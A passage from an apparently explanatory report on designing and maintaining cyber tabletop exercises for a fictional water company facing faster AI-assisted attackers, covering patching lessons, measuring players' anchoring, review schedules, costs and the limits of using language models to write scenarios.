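| After patching, check whether anyone got in first | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Test the patch on a spare controller first | Holds | Holds only if the test takes a few hours | Fails, because sites need protection sooner |
| Wait for a night of low demand | Holds | Fails | Fails |
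| Patch sites that are reachable from the internet first | Makes little difference | Holds | Not enough |
| Disconnect the controllers and run pumps by hand | Unnecessary and expensive | Holds as a fallback | Holds |

The company can put the first two lessons into its plan now. US federal agencies already apply the second. According to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026), a June 2026 directive gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and requires them to check for earlier break-ins, because a patch generally does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

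The other lessons need a condition. For example, the plan could tell staff to wait for a quiet night only while the signpost stays above a week. Waiting is the most dangerous lesson in the table because it works today, and staff will see that when they practise it. Manual pumping is a hedging action. The company may not need it until 2028 or later, but crews need months of training, so a drill at one site on one night is worth doing now.

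"Patch everything faster" does not belong in the table, because speed has drawbacks at every level. Smith reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to lead CISA's vulnerability response, warned that overly aggressive deadlines can overwhelm IT teams and make them worse at setting priorities. The directive therefore also lets agencies postpone low-risk fixes, in some cases until the next major upgrade.

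### Measuring what players remember

Organisers can check for anchoring with a one-page written questionnaire. Before the session, each player privately estimates how many hours attackers now need to exploit a newly announced flaw and how many they will need in a year, and says whether they would disconnect the pumps tonight if the supplier announced a flaw. Players answer again just after the session and six weeks later. Colleagues due to attend the next session answer the same questions at the same times, as a control group. The organisers should draw lots to decide who attends first, because people who volunteer early probably follow the news more closely.

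Just before the six-week answers, everyone reads the same short note with the current figure, to separate anchoring from ordinary learning. The results might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Median estimate of the hours attackers need now | Before | Just after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 500 | 60 | 150 |
| Colleagues who have not yet attended | 500 | 480 | 400 |

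Suppose the note at six weeks gives a figure of 400 hours. The control group accepts it, but players still say 150, so the exercise has left them with too high an estimate of AI's present ability. The gap between the groups was eightfold just after the session and is still about 2.7-fold. This mistake could do harm, because these players might shut down the pumps over a flaw that staff had weeks to fix. Their answers to the question about disconnecting the pumps show whether the mistake would affect what they do. To correct the estimate, the organisers could spend more time on the 480-hour version or end with a stronger correction. They could also use the laboratory remedy of asking players how the scenario's AI differs from current systems.

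With 20 people in each group, a comparison would reliably detect only a large effect, roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. Organisers could combine results from several sessions if they ask the same questions in each. The control group will probably hear something about the exercise from colleagues, which makes the measured effect smaller than the real one.

### A maintenance routine

The June 2026 directive is a useful precedent because it requires CISA to reassess the patching deadlines every fiscal year. According to Automox, CISA has also committed to tightening them if attackers' AI improves. CISA (2026) explains that AI may further narrow the time between a patch's release and an attack.

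Annual reviews would be too slow for the invented water company, since attackers would become about five times faster between reviews. The National AI Centre's facilitator guide, dated January 2026, has no review date, so nothing in it prompts anyone to check whether the scenarios are still valid.

A routine for the water company could look like this:

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | A security analyst | Looks up the chosen measures of attackers' speed and adds them, with dates, to the evidence note |
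| Every three months | The operations manager | Times a real patch, from the supplier's announcement to the last site |
| Two weeks before a session | The exercise lead and the analyst | Update the lowest level and check every statement about AI in the briefing and injects |
| Six weeks after a session | The exercise lead | Collects the last estimates and sends all past players a correction if the figures have changed |
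| By the review date | Someone who did not write the exercise | Recalculates the failure date, then approves the exercise with a new review date, changes it or withdraws it |

Some events should bring the review forward:

- The measured attack time falls below a week, or a timed patch takes longer than 72 hours.
- The publisher changes how it calculates the measure, as METR did with its time horizons in January 2026.
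- A real incident includes an action that no inject covers.
- A model with much stronger hacking abilities becomes available for anyone to download.
- The company changes its controllers or its supplier.

The review date should appear on the first page of every document, and nobody should run the exercise after that date until a reviewer has signed it off. Otherwise a busy organisation will postpone the review and keep using the old version. Small water companies that have no security analyst could share an evidence note through their trade association, but they would still have to time their own patches.

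### Comparing results and paying for updates

Changing the scenario makes it harder to tell whether an organisation has improved. The ECB accepts this and says that its reverse stress test is not comparable with the EU-wide tests that banks take every two years. The EU-wide tests continue, so supervisors have both kinds of information. A water company could keep the same wording for the 72-hour version every year and change only the others.

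It could also compare the number of months until the plan fails. In January 2027 the plan had 13.7 months left, and if nothing unexpected happened it would have 8.7 left on 1 June. Suppose the June review finds that patching now takes 60 hours and attackers need 300 hours instead of the expected 240. The plan then has 11.6 months left, 2.9 more than expected. Faster patching accounts for 1.3 of those extra months and slower progress by attackers for the other 1.6. Managers can therefore see what their own work achieved even though the scenario has changed.

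Cost is a more serious difficulty for small organisations. Hays and White (2024), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, put the price of a cyber tabletop run by an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000, and note that CISA's guidance suggests at least three months of planning. Many companies therefore hold at most one a year. But most of that money pays for choosing objectives, arranging meetings and writing a story, none of which has to change when attackers get faster. If two people spend two days updating the levels at $1,000 a day each, the update costs $4,000, a tenth of the price of a $40,000 exercise.

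Organisations can also save money by combining updates with work they already have to do. The ECB's test replaced a simulation that banks would otherwise have had to submit that year. A water company could update its exercise when it renews its insurance or reports to its regulator, if this happens before the review date. A company that cannot afford even this update should remove the numbers from its exercise and keep the questions about who decides.

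### Models that the public cannot see

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so public evidence lags behind actual capabilities. In the example, a delay between what attackers can do and what the planners can measure shortens the time remaining by the same amount. If the delay is four months, the plan fails after 9.7 months instead of 13.7, and the review on 1 June comes too late on the fastest trend. Planners who suspect such a delay should move the review earlier by the length of the delay.

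Most criminals cannot use an unreleased model either, so the full delay is probably too pessimistic for an exercise about ordinary crime. It is more reasonable for an exercise about a hostile state that may have stolen a model, or about an accident inside an AI company. The failure point stays the same whatever model the attackers have, because the water company loses if they need less than 72 hours. The six-hour version gives staff some practice against a system that nobody outside a laboratory has tested.

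### Language models as scenario writers

Many organisations will use a language model to write or update their scenarios because it is fast and cheap. The National AI Centre says it generated its three scenario concepts with help from AI. MS-ISAC's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) recommends this to American state and local governments that lack staff and money, but says they need to supply detailed data and prompts to get useful scenarios. Hays and White suggest "micro-tabletops", in which one engineer rehearses an attack with a chatbot as often as once a week.

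A language model learns from text written before a certain date, and that text mostly describes older AI systems. If a planner asks for an inject about an AI-assisted attack and gives no figures, the model may well describe AI as it was a year or more ago. The inject will read as smoothly as a current one, so planners who chose a language model to save time may not notice that it is out of date.

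A CIA project shows how a model's age can affect an exercise. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) gave players AI assistants in a wargame. The trial run used Mistral 7B, a small model whose knowledge ended in 2022, and some players became frustrated when it could not answer questions about current events. The organisers switched to a much larger model, GPT-4o, for the real game in April 2025. Everyone who answered the survey afterwards agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but this was their impression, and the survey could not show whether the answers were out of date.

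The choice of model can also affect the plot. Brennan and colleagues noticed that Mistral 7B often steered towards diplomatic negotiation, even when told to play a character who would not negotiate. GPT-3.5 did this less. If a planner used such a model to play an attacker, the attacker might be unusually reasonable, and participants would have no way of knowing why.

The remedy is to use the model for writing and not as a source of facts. The planner gives it the dated evidence note and the effect to portray, such as an attack six hours after the announcement, and tells it to add no other facts about AI. A person then checks each inject against the note. Before starting, the planner can quickly see how outdated the model's knowledge is by asking it what the best current AI systems can do and comparing the answer with the note. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the instruction "Include unexpected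 consequences" was enough to make a model invent plausible outside events. Such events are useful for plots but need checking, because they can include invented or outdated AI abilities.

Language models may be more valuable for testing a scenario before people play it. Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute between two fictional countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one of the 20 runs when both leaders wanted peace above all, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. They advise against trusting the exact frequencies. The water company's planners could run their scenario the same way at 480, 72 and 6 hours. If the simulated managers made the same decisions at every speed, the planners would have reason to check whether the injects give players enough information to notice the change in speed.
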